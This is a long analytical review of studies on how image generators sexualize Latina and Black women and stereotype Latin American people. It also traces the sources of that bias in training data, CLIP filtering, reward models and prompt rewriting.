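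Their inspection of the images adds useful evidence, especially because headshots are easy to tell from pictures of the body. But they give no counts for each country and don't mention having the images rated by people who didn't know the prompts, which would be the simplest way to check the result.

### A "Latin woman" on a construction site

*A Mulher Latina na IA Generativa* (Sanches, Zampronio and Medeiros, 2024), a small Brazilian study, had similar results. It tested Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 with two prompts in Portuguese, running each five times per generator. One prompt was for a woman who works in construction, and the other was for a "mulher latina" (Latin woman) in the same job.

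Construction is a useful choice because workers need practical clothes, so low necklines are harder to explain there than on a beach. The researchers saw revealing clothes and poses for both prompts, and more of them when the prompt said "latina". The women in general also followed a conventional beauty standard, which the researchers define as white, thin and curvy with straight hair. The "Latin women" varied more in appearance. Stable Diffusion gave some of them Indigenous features, and DALL-E produced a wide range of skin tones.

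The study used five runs per prompt and had no counts or independent ratings, so it can't show how large the difference is. But it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to English prompts, Stable Diffusion or prompts that name a country.

### Black women and girls

The most direct comparison of adult Black and white women also comes from Brazil, and its result conflicts with the low Ethiopian score. In April and May 2023, Moura and Braga, in *A inteligência artificial e a criação de conteúdo*, generated 72 pictures of Black women and 72 of white women with Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and a smaller tool, ImgCreator. Each prompt described a healthy, curious, smiling woman in her thirties with curly hair, in a wheelchair, and only her race varied.

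Breasts or hips were exposed or prominent in 52 of the 144 pictures. The researchers judged 38 pictures of Black women to be more sensual, which they report was more than twice the number for white women. If the other 14 of the 52 pictures showed white women, the rates were 53 percent for Black women and 19 percent for white women. The degree of sexualization also differed between "Black woman" and "Black female", but not between the equivalent terms for white women.

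A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two researchers rated the pictures themselves, and a viewer's stereotypes can affect what looks sensual. About 90 percent of the pictures also contained visual errors linked to the wheelchair, such as badly proportioned bodies, which could have affected the ratings. The conflict with the Ethiopian result may be due to the different generators, or to the difference between naming a race and naming a country.

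*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) studied a related stereotype, in which people see Black girls as older and more sexual than white girls of the same age. The researchers generated 360 images with each of four systems. Their prompts asked for a Black or white girl aged 10, 14 or 18 in a dress, and included an adjective they expected to bring out the bias. Each image was rated six times, from a pool of 192 American raters who estimated the girl's age and scored how revealing her clothes were.

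Raters judged Black girls to be up to 2.2 years older than white girls in images from Meta's generator and up to 3.5 years older in images from Playground v2.5. Playground also showed Black girls in more revealing clothes than white girls at all three ages, by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The clothing gap in Meta's images was smaller, between 0.2 and 0.3 points, and clearly significant at only one age. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev had no consistent gap in perceived age or clothing.

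The differences between generators seem real. Raters who shared the stereotype could have overestimated the ages of Black girls, but a constant bias of that kind should have appeared in the results for all four generators. In Stable Diffusion's images, raters judged the youngest Black girls to be younger than their white counterparts. Because of the choice of adjectives, however, the test doesn't show what an ordinary prompt would produce.

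Castleman and Korolova left Latina girls out of their image test to save money, but included them when they asked language models to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature" and "defiant". On average, the models rated Black girls 0.62 points higher than white girls, and Latina girls 0.45 points higher. They also rated Black and Latina girls higher on traits such as "kind", by 0.43 and 0.30 points, so the part specific to the stereotype is closer to 0.19 and 0.15 points. These figures suggest that the bias is slightly weaker against Latina girls than against Black girls, but they cover only text.

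Separate results for adult Black women come mainly from one small Brazilian study and one score for Ethiopian women. There appear to be none for Afro-Latina women. The existing results can't show how a model would depict them, because a prompt for an Afro-Colombian woman could produce the sexualized style that Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave Colombian women or the neutral style it gave Ethiopian women.

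### Newer generators

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a repeat of the nationality test. The researchers generated 13,200 images each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, asking for front photos of Asian, Black and white men and women, and used an NSFW classifier from the same developer as the earlier test's. The classifier flagged images of women more often than images of men for both versions. The researchers also saw more exposed skin on women's necks, shoulders and chests, whatever adjective the prompt contained. Their written analysis of these results compares women with men but not Black women with white women, and no prompt asked for a Latina woman.

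Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, did include Latina and Black women. They tested reward models, which score images for qualities such as how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers started with a generated image and repeatedly adjusted the noise it was generated from to raise its score. Their prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women, and many also named one of six racial or ethnic groups and an everyday situation, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike.

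Using a reward model called PickScore raised the share of images that an NSFW classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This makes the result more convincing, because the skin measure counts pixels and doesn't depend on a classifier's definition of sexual content. But the results are broken down by gender, not race, so they don't show whether Latina or Black women were sexualised more than white women.

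People don't always rate generated images of women as more NSFW than those of men. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated images of women from neutral prompts as less NSFW than images of men from positive or negative prompts. Negative wording raised the ratings for women. Comparing ratings across nationalities therefore requires keeping the rest of the prompt constant, as Ghosh and Caliskan did.

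Users' requests also matter. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined a sample of images from CivitAI, a website where people share generated images and customized generators. About 85 percent of the images of women were rated above the site's safest level, compared with 74 percent of the images of men. Many users presumably wanted such pictures, so these figures don't show how a generator responds to a neutral request. They also don't compare women of different nationalities or races.

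### What a stricter filter would block

Filters can reduce sexualized output without making it equal across groups. Ghosh and Caliskan informally tried Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to suppress inappropriate content. For prompts whose images had averaged 0.6 to 0.8 on the "sexy" score, the average fell to 0.4 to 0.5, which is still higher than the 0.32 for American women in the unmodified system.

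Filtering the training data doesn't seem to be enough either. Doh and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 used NSFW classifiers to clean its data, yet its images of women still triggered more NSFW flags than those of men. There are no separate results for Latina women, so it's unclear whether the gap between nationalities shrank.

A filter that blocks finished images can also remove harmless ones. Suppose it blocks 10 of 50 pictures of Colombian women and 2 of 50 pictures of British women. The main problem is the generator if 9 of those 10 Colombian pictures were sexualised, but the filter if only 2 were. Users see black squares either way. NSFW classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men, so some blocked pictures of Latin American women were probably harmless, but no one appears to have counted them. If a generator is openly available, researchers could turn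 the filter off and ask people who haven't seen the prompts to rate the blocked images.

Blocking images can upset users even when the filter is right. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), researchers showed people images that Stable Diffusion had generated for their own nationality. Three women, from Mexico, Venezuela and Egypt, each saw at least one black square among 50 images of "a person" from their country, though the prompts hadn't mentioned women. All three were angry when they learned what the squares meant.

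Some companies' image generators refuse certain requests before generating anything. Castleman and Korolova left Google's Imagen models out of their study because the models refused so many requests for pictures of minors. Such refusals prevent harmful images but make it harder for outsiders to check for racial bias. Meta's generator refused some of the study's most suggestive prompts less often for Black girls than for white or Asian girls, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test did not include Latina girls.

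## How are Latin American and Afro-descended people stereotyped when a prompt names them?

Image generators often dress people from a named Latin American country in the same costume, whatever they are doing. In one test, Stable Diffusion showed Mexicans wearing sombreros while cooking, hiking and playing soccer. For Afro-descended people in Latin America, the best-known evidence is a single picture that a Brazilian politician received in 2023. Experiments suggest that stereotyped images can change viewers' beliefs about a group, at least in the short term, but the most detailed experiments did not test beliefs about Latinos.

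### Renata Souza's picture

In October 2023, an image generator hosted by Microsoft gave Renata Souza, a Black state legislator in Rio de Janeiro, a picture of a woman holding a gun. She was trying to make a poster of herself as a character in a Pixar-style film, a popular trend on Brazilian social media at the time. According to The Brazilian Report, she says she asked for a Black woman with an afro and African-patterned clothing in front of a favela, a poor and largely self-built neighborhood.

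The linguist Júlio Araújo's *Racismo algorítmico e inteligência artificial* (2024) describes the picture as showing a woman with a full afro, wearing a white T-shirt under a reddish blazer, with colorful houses stacked up a hillside behind her. The tool followed the request for race, hair and setting, but left out the African pattern and added a weapon. Souza posted the picture on Instagram with the caption "Racismo algorítmico" (algorithmic racism). She asked why a Black woman raised in a favela couldn't be somewhere that wasn't violent, and what made this "desinteligência artificial" (artificial unintelligence) connect her body and identity with a gun. Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

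In *Racismo algorítmico e microagressões nas redes sociais* (2024), Araújo analyzed the comments on Souza's October 26 post and on two newspapers' posts about it. Some commenters blamed her for using the word "favela". Others accused her of faking the result, said that software can't be responsible for racism, belittled her work as a legislator, or claimed that the woman in the picture was a police officer. Araújo interprets these reactions as microaggressions, small slights that deny or minimize someone's experience of racism.

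By Souza's account, the tool armed a Black woman when nobody had asked for a weapon. But one picture can't show how often this happens. If a gun appeared in only 1 percent of pictures from similar prompts, and 300 people tried one, the chance that at least one of them would get a gun is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The person who gets the gun is also the one most likely to post about it.

One picture also can't show which words in the prompt produced the weapon. The commenters who blamed "favela" could be right. To test this, a researcher could generate a few hundred pictures each of a Black woman in a favela, a Black woman in an office, a white woman in a favela, and a white woman in an office, then count the guns. If the guns appeared in the favela regardless of race, the tool would still be stereotyping people who live in favelas. If they appeared mainly when the woman was Black, the problem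 would be race. They might also appear only when the prompt placed a Black woman in a favela.

Araújo goes further and writes of the algorithm's intention to link these elements. A single image isn't enough evidence of intention, because each image depends partly on random noise. He also connects the red blazer with danger and with Souza's left-wing party, though he cautions that colors have no fixed meaning.

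A related association appears in much larger samples from another generator, Stable Diffusion XL. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) used it to make 10,000 images for each of 32 professions and eight attributes, such as "beautiful" and "criminal", and labeled the faces with a race classifier they had built. The classifier labeled most of the people in the images for "criminal" and for "poor" as Black. It gave the same label to 88 percent of security guards and 54 percent of cleaners, but only 6 percent of doctors and 3 percent of accountants. The figure for "a photo of a person" was 33 percent.

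These prompts named a trait and left race to the generator, whereas Souza's prompt named a race and the tool added the gun. Rates in the two directions can differ greatly. For example, nearly all of a generator's astronauts might be men even if hardly any of its men are astronauts. The results for "criminal" make Souza's picture less surprising, but they don't show how often a request for a Black woman produces a gun.

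Latinos made up a small share of every profession, from below 1 percent of salespeople and accountants to 10.7 percent of cleaners and 11.0 percent of TikTokers. Like other race classifiers, the one used for these figures counts people as Latino if their appearance fits its category.

### The same costume for every activity

A sombrero is clearly a stereotype when it still appears in images of situations where almost nobody would wear one. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. They define exoticism as exaggerating particular features of a culture in broad depictions of it, often at the expense of accuracy.

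The researchers chose 13 countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania, and compared them with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. For each country, they first asked Stable Diffusion for a person from that country, with no activity, as a baseline. They then asked for a person from the same country at home, at work, cooking, getting groceries, hiking, and playing tennis, golf or soccer, with 25 images per prompt. They used CLIP to score how similar the activity images were to the baseline. Because the nationality stayed the same, a lower score means that the activity changed the picture more.

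In two examples from the paper, a pair of images with different clothes and backgrounds scored 0.37, and a pair that differed only in the background scored 0.91. The table shows the average scores for the four Latin American countries and the three comparison countries.

| Person from | Average similarity to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.74 |
| Venezuela | 0.70 |
| Honduras | 0.68 |
| Colombia | 0.63 |
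| United Kingdom | 0.42 |
| Australia | 0.42 |
| United States | 0.36 |

All four Latin American countries scored far above the comparison countries, but they were not the most extreme cases. The other nine countries averaged 0.76, and Papua New Guinea reached 0.88 because Stable Diffusion kept showing shirtless people with face paint. Colombia had the lowest score of the 13.

Ghosh and colleagues saw that the images showed American and British people in clothes that suited the activity, such as aprons for cooking, polo shirts for golf and office clothes for work, while Mexican people wore sombreros across activities. A picture of a Mexican person at work that ChatGPT made using DALL-E 3 also included a sombrero, but the researchers made too few images with that system to measure a pattern.

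CLIP scores reflect the whole picture, so they can't show on their own that clothing is responsible. If Stable Diffusion depicted every Mexican person with nearly the same face and pose on the same dusty street, the score would be high even if the clothes differed. The researchers checked whether similar clothes in different colors scored too low and found no such error. The opposite error, a high score for people in different clothes, matters more here.

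It would help to know how similar the baseline images are within each country. Suppose the average similarity between pairs of baseline images is 0.80 for Mexico and 0.45 for the United States. Adding an activity would then lower it by only 0.06 for Mexico and 0.09 for the United States. Most of the gap in the table would exist because Stable Diffusion varies Mexicans less even when the prompt names no activity. That would still be a stereotype, but fixing it would require more varied people as well as different clothes.

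Ghosh and colleagues argue that measuring similarity with CLIP adds no bias because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP itself. But if both give a sombrero more weight than anything else in a picture of a Mexican, the measurement could exaggerate how similar two pictures look to a person. The visual inspection is therefore important evidence, and it makes the costume explanation convincing for Mexico, the only Latin American country whose images the main discussion describes in detail. For Colombia, Honduras and Venezuela, we know that the pictures changed little, but not which features stayed the same.

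### Groups within a country

A prompt for "a person from Colombia" doesn't test how a generator depicts Afro-Colombians. Ghosh and colleagues found that naming a group within a country can greatly change the images. When prompts asked for caps, Stable Diffusion showed Americans in baseball caps but Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear. In images of people at work, Americans sat at desks, while Indigenous Americans handled sticks in what looked like a rural setting. These differences were not visible in the average American score of 0.36.

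They also compared groups within India. A college professor described as Brahmin, the most privileged caste group, appeared in a classroom. One described as Dalit, from the groups that the caste system treats as outcasts, taught outdoors to students sitting on the ground. A Muslim bowler on the national cricket team wore a religious cap, while a Hindu bowler did not. These comparisons are qualitative. The researchers made 25 Stable Diffusion images and one DALL-E 3 image for each prompt and discuss selected examples.

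By analogy, prompting for an "Afro-Colombian" or "Indigenous Mexican" person could add poverty or a costume to an image where "Colombian" or "Mexican" would not, but the study tested no such groups in Latin America. Its authors all grew up in India and noticed details that outsiders could easily miss, such as the small, low table at which a Dalit student was reading. Someone who knows Honduras or Venezuela as well might notice just as much in the images for those countries.

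Souza's case also depended on local knowledge. The word "favela" in the prompt may have led the image generator to add the gun, and an auditor who varies only nationality would not type that word.

### Traditional clothes across 206 nationalities

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, covered far more countries, using two commercial generators, DALL-E 3 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also called Nano Banana Pro). He asked each generator for one image of each of five scenes for every nationality, 2,060 images in total. The scenes were a couple cooking, people drinking coffee, people jogging, people playing soccer and someone working from home on a laptop. He counted an image as "traditional" if at least one person wore clothes that looked traditional for the country or its region. For jogging and soccer, he also recorded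 whether anyone taking part wore something impractical.

| | DALL-E 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional clothes, all five activities | 31.1% | 25.7% |
| Impractical clothes, jogging and soccer | 13.6% | 18.2% |

The newer model used traditional clothes somewhat less often, but it put joggers and soccer players in impractical clothes more often. Its results appear to be the most recent on this question, and they show that the problem isn't limited to Stable Diffusion.

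Traditional clothes in an image can be accurate, because many people in some countries wear them every day. The figures for impractical clothes are better evidence of a stereotype, since few people anywhere go jogging in formal robes. However, the "impractical" label also covers Western suits, so it is an imperfect measure.

Latin America was not among the regions most often depicted with traditional clothes. These clothes appeared in 70.4 percent of images for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 percent for South Asia, compared with about 22 percent for all other regions combined. Sub-Saharan Africa was also disproportionately affected, so the remaining regions, including Latin America, must average less than 22 percent. According to Alsudais, an earlier study, ViSAGe (2024), also found that visual stereotypes affect people from some regions more than others.

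Traditional clothes appeared more often for poorer countries, at 53.3 percent for low-income countries and 41.6 percent for the next income group. But income and region overlap, and traditional clothes were more strongly associated with region (Cramér's V of 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1) than with income (0.28).

The study had too few images per country to rank individual countries. Mexico, for example, had only ten, one for each combination of activity and generator. A picture also gets the label if even one person in it wears traditional clothes, so pictures with more people are more likely to get it. If each person had a 10 percent chance of wearing them, independently of the others, a picture of five people would get the label 41 percent of the time. This may be why the laptop prompt, which specified one person, had the lowest share. People in the same picture probably dress alike, so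 the real effect is likely to be smaller.

Prompt rewriting may also contribute to DALL-E 3's results. Alsudais had access to the prompts as rewritten by OpenAI's system, and the word "traditional" appeared in 50.3 percent of those for images with traditional clothes and 16.6 percent of those for the other images. If these figures cover all 1,030 DALL-E 3 images, we calculate that about 58 percent of the images had traditional clothes when the rewritten prompt contained the word, compared with 21 percent when it did not.

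That doesn't prove that the word caused the generator to show those clothes. The word sometimes described food or furnishings, and a country's name could lead both the rewriting system and the generator toward traditional depictions. Based on the 21 percent, rewriting is probably not the only cause.

Automatic checks may favor pictures with stereotyped clothing rather than flag them. Alsudais used CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and the vision-language model GPT-4.1 mini to score how well each picture matched its prompt. Pictures with traditional clothes scored higher when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when he removed the country's name. A developer who used such scores to choose the best of several pictures of Peruvians having coffee could therefore choose the one with the most traditional clothes.

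### How alike are the faces?

Like the clothes, the faces in these images are repetitive. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of six racial groups with Stable Diffusion XL, then used a face-recognition network to calculate each face's average similarity to the others in its group. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the most varied. Latino faces averaged 0.54.

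The researchers then retrained the generator on photographs of real people from FFHQ, one of the collections in which Thong and colleagues had found few faces with dark, yellowish skin. Similarity fell to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and 0.39 for Latino faces, the largest drops among the six groups.

As in Mucher and colleagues' test, some of the similarity in the first result could come from the face-recognition network itself. But the same network found much more variety in the Latino faces generated after retraining, so at least part of the original similarity must have come from the images. Without a score for photographs of real Latinos, we can't tell whether 0.39 is a realistic level of variety.

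FFHQ has no race labels, so the researchers used their own classifier to label the photographs, and it labeled 2,731 of them Latino. This selection left out any Latinos the classifier labeled White or Black, so the retrained generator's added variety may be limited to faces the classifier would label Latino.

### What the images do to viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether such images influence people. They ran four preregistered experiments on US residents whose first language was English. Participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each, such as the person's age, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a set that fit a stereotype (labeled "non-inclusive"), and others saw a more varied set ("inclusive"). For each question, a control group of another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The last two columns compare the viewers'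 estimates with the control group's.

| Percentage to estimate | Non-inclusive set | Inclusive set | Estimate after non-inclusive set | Estimate after inclusive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant change | Lower |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
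| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six with covered heads | Three covered, three uncovered | Higher | Lower |

The inclusive pictures lowered the estimate in all four experiments, and the non-inclusive ones raised it in three. In the remaining experiment, which asked about race, six White faces made no significant difference. Participants may already have thought of these professions as mostly White, leaving less room for the pictures to raise their estimates.

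The researchers told some participants that the pictures came from AI and others that an artist had made them, but this made no significant difference. A warning label might therefore do little to protect viewers, although the researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

A lower estimate of the share of White people in a profession isn't always more accurate, though AlDahoul and colleagues describe it as a reduction in bias. Suppose 70 percent of the people in a profession are White, and participants who see no pictures estimate 72 percent. If seeing pictures of six people of six different races lowers the estimate to 60 percent, the error grows from 2 percentage points to 10. To judge accuracy, we would have to compare the estimates with actual employment figures.

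Participants also gave their estimates right after looking closely at six pictures. Some may have used the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, or guessed the purpose of the experiment. The results show that a few images can influence an answer given moments later, but not that the effect lasts or changes how people treat anyone.

The two experiments on costume and appearance are the closest parallel to the Mexican sombreros, since they also concern a feature that the generator gives to nearly everyone in a group. Seeing six Mexicans in sombreros would probably raise an American's estimate of how many Mexicans wear them. But people who know many Mexicans might be harder to influence, and more people in the United States probably know Mexicans than Middle Easterners, so the effect may not be the same size for Mexicans.

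*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* looks at judgments about individuals instead of percentages. Participants saw sets of six real faces: a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Some participants also saw images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the control group saw abstract fractal patterns. Of the 100 generated managers, 85 were White men and 4 were not White. The paper concludes that AI can alter social judgments. No set included a Latino face, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such images make people less likely to think of Latinos as managers.

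People also help spread stereotypes when they choose which pictures to use. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults and an analysis of 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva. According to a summary of the paper, people were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped, partly because of what was available and partly because of their existing biases. Telling them about the stereotypes could lead them to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless.

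Few people would knowingly put Souza's armed woman on a campaign poster. But someone choosing a picture for a menu or a schoolbook may think a cheerful Mexican cook in a sombrero is harmless, in which case a warning about stereotypes would probably not change their choice.

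## Where in these systems do the biases come from?

Bias enters at several stages. A sombrero in a picture of a Mexican could come from the photographs that developers collected, the filters that selected among them, the encoder that links words to images, or a language model that rewrote the user's prompt. The most convincing tests change one stage and keep the others the same. Researchers have done this for prompt rewriting and for the scoring models that steer some generators. Training data is probably the largest source, but most of the evidence on race shows only that what the models produce resembles what the data contain.

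### Who appears in the training data

People wrote COCO's captions for research, but the developers of later models mostly took images and text straight from the web. An early example is Google Conceptual Captions, with 3.3 million web images. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had online workers label 35,347 people in 18,889 of these images. The workers labeled 79.7 percent as lighter-skinned and 15.7 percent as darker-skinned. This gap of 64 percentage points is wider than COCO's 52.9, and the researchers conclude that the web collection is less balanced.

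That conclusion depends on how one measures balance. Google Conceptual Captions has about five lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person, while COCO has seven and a half, so by ratio Conceptual Captions is somewhat more balanced, though still far from even. Its gap in percentage points is larger mainly because the workers left under 5 percent of people without a skin-tone label, compared with 31 percent in COCO. The workers labeled 62.5 percent of the people in Conceptual Captions as White and no more than 10 percent as any other group. They labeled 13,651 people as White men and 823 as Black women.

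Models don't always perform worse on groups that are rare in a dataset. Garcia and colleagues also tested how well CLIP matches images to captions. It ranked the correct caption first for 31.1 percent of images of darker-skinned people and 30.2 percent of images of lighter-skinned people. The researchers suggest that captions mention skin tone more often when it is dark, which makes those captions easier to match. The score was lowest for images of Latino people, at 21.4 percent, but there were only 28 of these images.

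A much larger count covers LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images and captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used a classifier to label about 200 million people. The classifier labeled about 28 percent as White and about 7 percent as Black, and found no clear sign of race for more than half. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of Black people was 51 percent higher than in the whole collection, the share of Latinos was 19 percent higher, and the share of White people was 22 percent lower.

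The same researchers tested how well the data predict a model's bias. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the matching images showed women, then measured how strongly the model associated the word with women. The data predicted roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias between words, both in CLIP and in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The result for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white, so even the most detailed study doesn't show how much of a model's racial bias comes from such pairings.

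Changing the training data affects what these models produce. When AlDahoul and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion XL on a different set of photographs, the Latino faces it generated became much more varied. Larger training sets also changed how often CLIP-style models labeled Black and Latino men "criminal", although other training choices may have contributed. Neither experiment shows which images or captions were responsible.

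### Sexual material under the word "Latina"

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M shortly after its release. They typed ordinary words into its public search page, and the results for "Latina", "Black-woman" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") included images from pornographic websites.

The search page used CLIP to rank images, so the results could partly reflect CLIP's bias. The researchers also searched the captions directly. "Latina" appeared in the captions of 37,769 images, and 28.2 percent of those images had at least one of seven sexual terms in the caption or web address. The figure was 34.1 percent for "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and 16.4 percent for "nun".

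The 28.2 percent is a rough estimate. The seven terms included "hot" and "adult", which are often harmless. If the search also counted letters inside longer words, as simple text searches often do, "hot" would have matched "photo" and "hotel". LAION's automatic label marked only 918 of the 10,658 "Latina" matches as NSFW. The researchers take this as a sign that the label is unreliable, but it could also mean their word list flagged many harmless images. They give no figure for "woman" or "white woman", so the count doesn't show how much more sexualized the "Latina" images were.

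Still, the search results make it easy to see how a generator could learn to sexualize Latin American women, as Stable Diffusion 2.1 did. To confirm the cause, someone would have to train the same generator with and without this material, which no one appears to have done.

### What the filters keep

Most web captions describe their images badly, so developers discard the worst matches. They often use CLIP to score how similar each image is to its caption and keep only pairs above a cut-off, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M.

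A high score doesn't guarantee a fair or accurate caption. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. One that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so the filter would have kept only the second. For a portrait of Barack Obama, a caption falsely claiming he was born in Kenya passed, while a plain description of him as a former president did not. The researchers made up these captions to expose the problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

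Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the filter to a real collection of 12.8 million image-text pairs, with the cut-off set to keep the best 30 percent. The filter kept 48 percent of the pairs with English text. Spanish and Portuguese had lower rates but were among the next highest, and most of the websites with the lowest rates were non-Western. This test can't separate Mexican websites from Spanish ones, or Brazilian from Portuguese, so the effect on Latin America is unclear.

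In a sample of about 11,000 images with one face each, those that CLIP classified as Black passed the CLIP filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian. White faces were the majority before and after filtering. The groups reflect CLIP's classifications, not how people identify themselves, and some groups may appear more often on websites with good captions. But the result is evidence against the explanation that CLIP filtering makes image generators depict more white people by discarding images of everyone else.

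Filtering could still affect how Latinas appear. Captions with a word such as "Latina" or "Latino" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned a woman than when they mentioned a man. Hong and colleagues connect this with the sexualization of Latinas in American media, but they did not check whether the images that passed were sexual.

Some developers also filter images by an aesthetic score, a prediction of how much people would like an image. The developers of Stable Diffusion used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that, with a cut-off of 6.5, images with captions mentioning women were more likely to pass, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fail. This finding does not show whether the filter favors particular skin tones.

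*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested the effect of skin tone by lightening or darkening only the skin in a photograph, by up to 15 points of L*. For 210 real faces, the LAION predictor generally scored the original photograph above both lighter and darker versions. Darkening lowered the score slightly more than lightening, but using the predictor to choose the best of four candidates did not measurably shift skin tone. The same predictor strongly favored darker versions of faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL, so testing only generated images would have given the wrong answer for photographs.

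Xu's result makes it unlikely that the predictor strongly favors light skin in itself. A real filter could still treat groups unequally, because it compares photographs of different people, and those photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and photographer.

### Scores that steer the generator

Developers can also use scores to adjust a generator's output, and the evidence of harm is stronger for this use. Xu reports a result from Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit of reward models, which also found increased sexualization of women. When the researchers adjusted images to raise their scores from two reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80 percent of the people who were Black in the original images were classified as White afterward. The prompt and the generator stayed the same, so adjusting the images for a higher score caused the change.

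This is consistent with Xu's findings, because a reward model could favor white people without favoring lighter versions of the same face. A 15-point shift in lightness doesn't change hair or facial features, whereas the audit's adjustments could change the whole person.

### Why "person" can mean a white person

Linguists call a category "unmarked" if people treat it as the default and don't name it. In English, for example, "nurse" is unmarked, while "male nurse" is marked. According to Balestri, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that CLIP tends to match white and male faces with the plain label "person", and other faces with labels that name the person's race or gender. CLIP-like models also associate being American with being white.

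The test for this kind of default compares two sentences for each face:

unmarked share = faces closer to "a photo of a person" than to "a photo of a white person" / all white faces

Researchers repeat the calculation for other groups, using the label that matches each group. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) did this with three sets of faces. The shares for white faces were 51, 54 and 33 percent, and the shares for other groups were significantly lower in at least two of the sets. White is therefore the default only relative to other groups, since CLIP favored the label naming race for about half of the white faces in two sets and for most of them in the third.

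Wolfe and Caliskan also tested what happens when CLIP guides an image generator. The generator changes an image repeatedly, keeping the changes that CLIP scores as closer to the prompt. When they started with images of Black people and used prompts that named a national identity, the generator could lighten the people's skin. Because CLIP's scores determine which changes are kept, this test gives more direct evidence about CLIP than an ordinary audit of finished images does.

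Studies of CLIP provide less direct evidence about later image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used only CLIP's text encoder and learned to make images from its own training data. The encoder may have represented "person" and "American" as similar to descriptions of white people, but the image network could also have learned to depict white people by default from its training photographs. Separating these two effects would require changing the text encoder and retraining the rest of the system on the same data.

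### What a language model adds to the prompt

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined how language models in commercial products rewrite users' prompts. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without naming a country. They then added a country and translated the prompt into a language spoken there, which gave 31 combinations of language and place. Mexico was the only Latin American country included.

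The researchers submitted all the prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, which disclose the rewritten text to developers. To measure how much a country changed the rewriting, they converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated:

markedness = 1 − similarity between the rewritten prompts with and without the country

The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and the United Kingdom came next. The highest score was 0.47, for Finland in Finnish. The American prompts had an advantage because they were in English, like the prompts that named no country, while the Mexican ones were in Spanish. But language can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts for Australia and one set for India were also in English.

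The researchers also looked for words that each system added unusually often for one country. The table shows the top five for Mexico and the United States. *Papel picado* (counted as two words) is decorative cut paper, and talavera is a style of painted pottery.

| System | Added for Mexico | Added for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, *papel picado* | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket |
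| GPT Image 1.5 | *papel picado*, talavera, mural, tacos | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid |
| Imagen 4 | *papel picado*, mariachi, colonial, talavera | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

"Sombrero" was among the top ten words for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen, but not in GPT Image. Stereotyped additions also appeared for wealthy Western countries. Switzerland and Finland scored among the highest on the study's measure of how narrow and repetitive the added words were, because the systems added snow or mountains to prompts on almost any subject.

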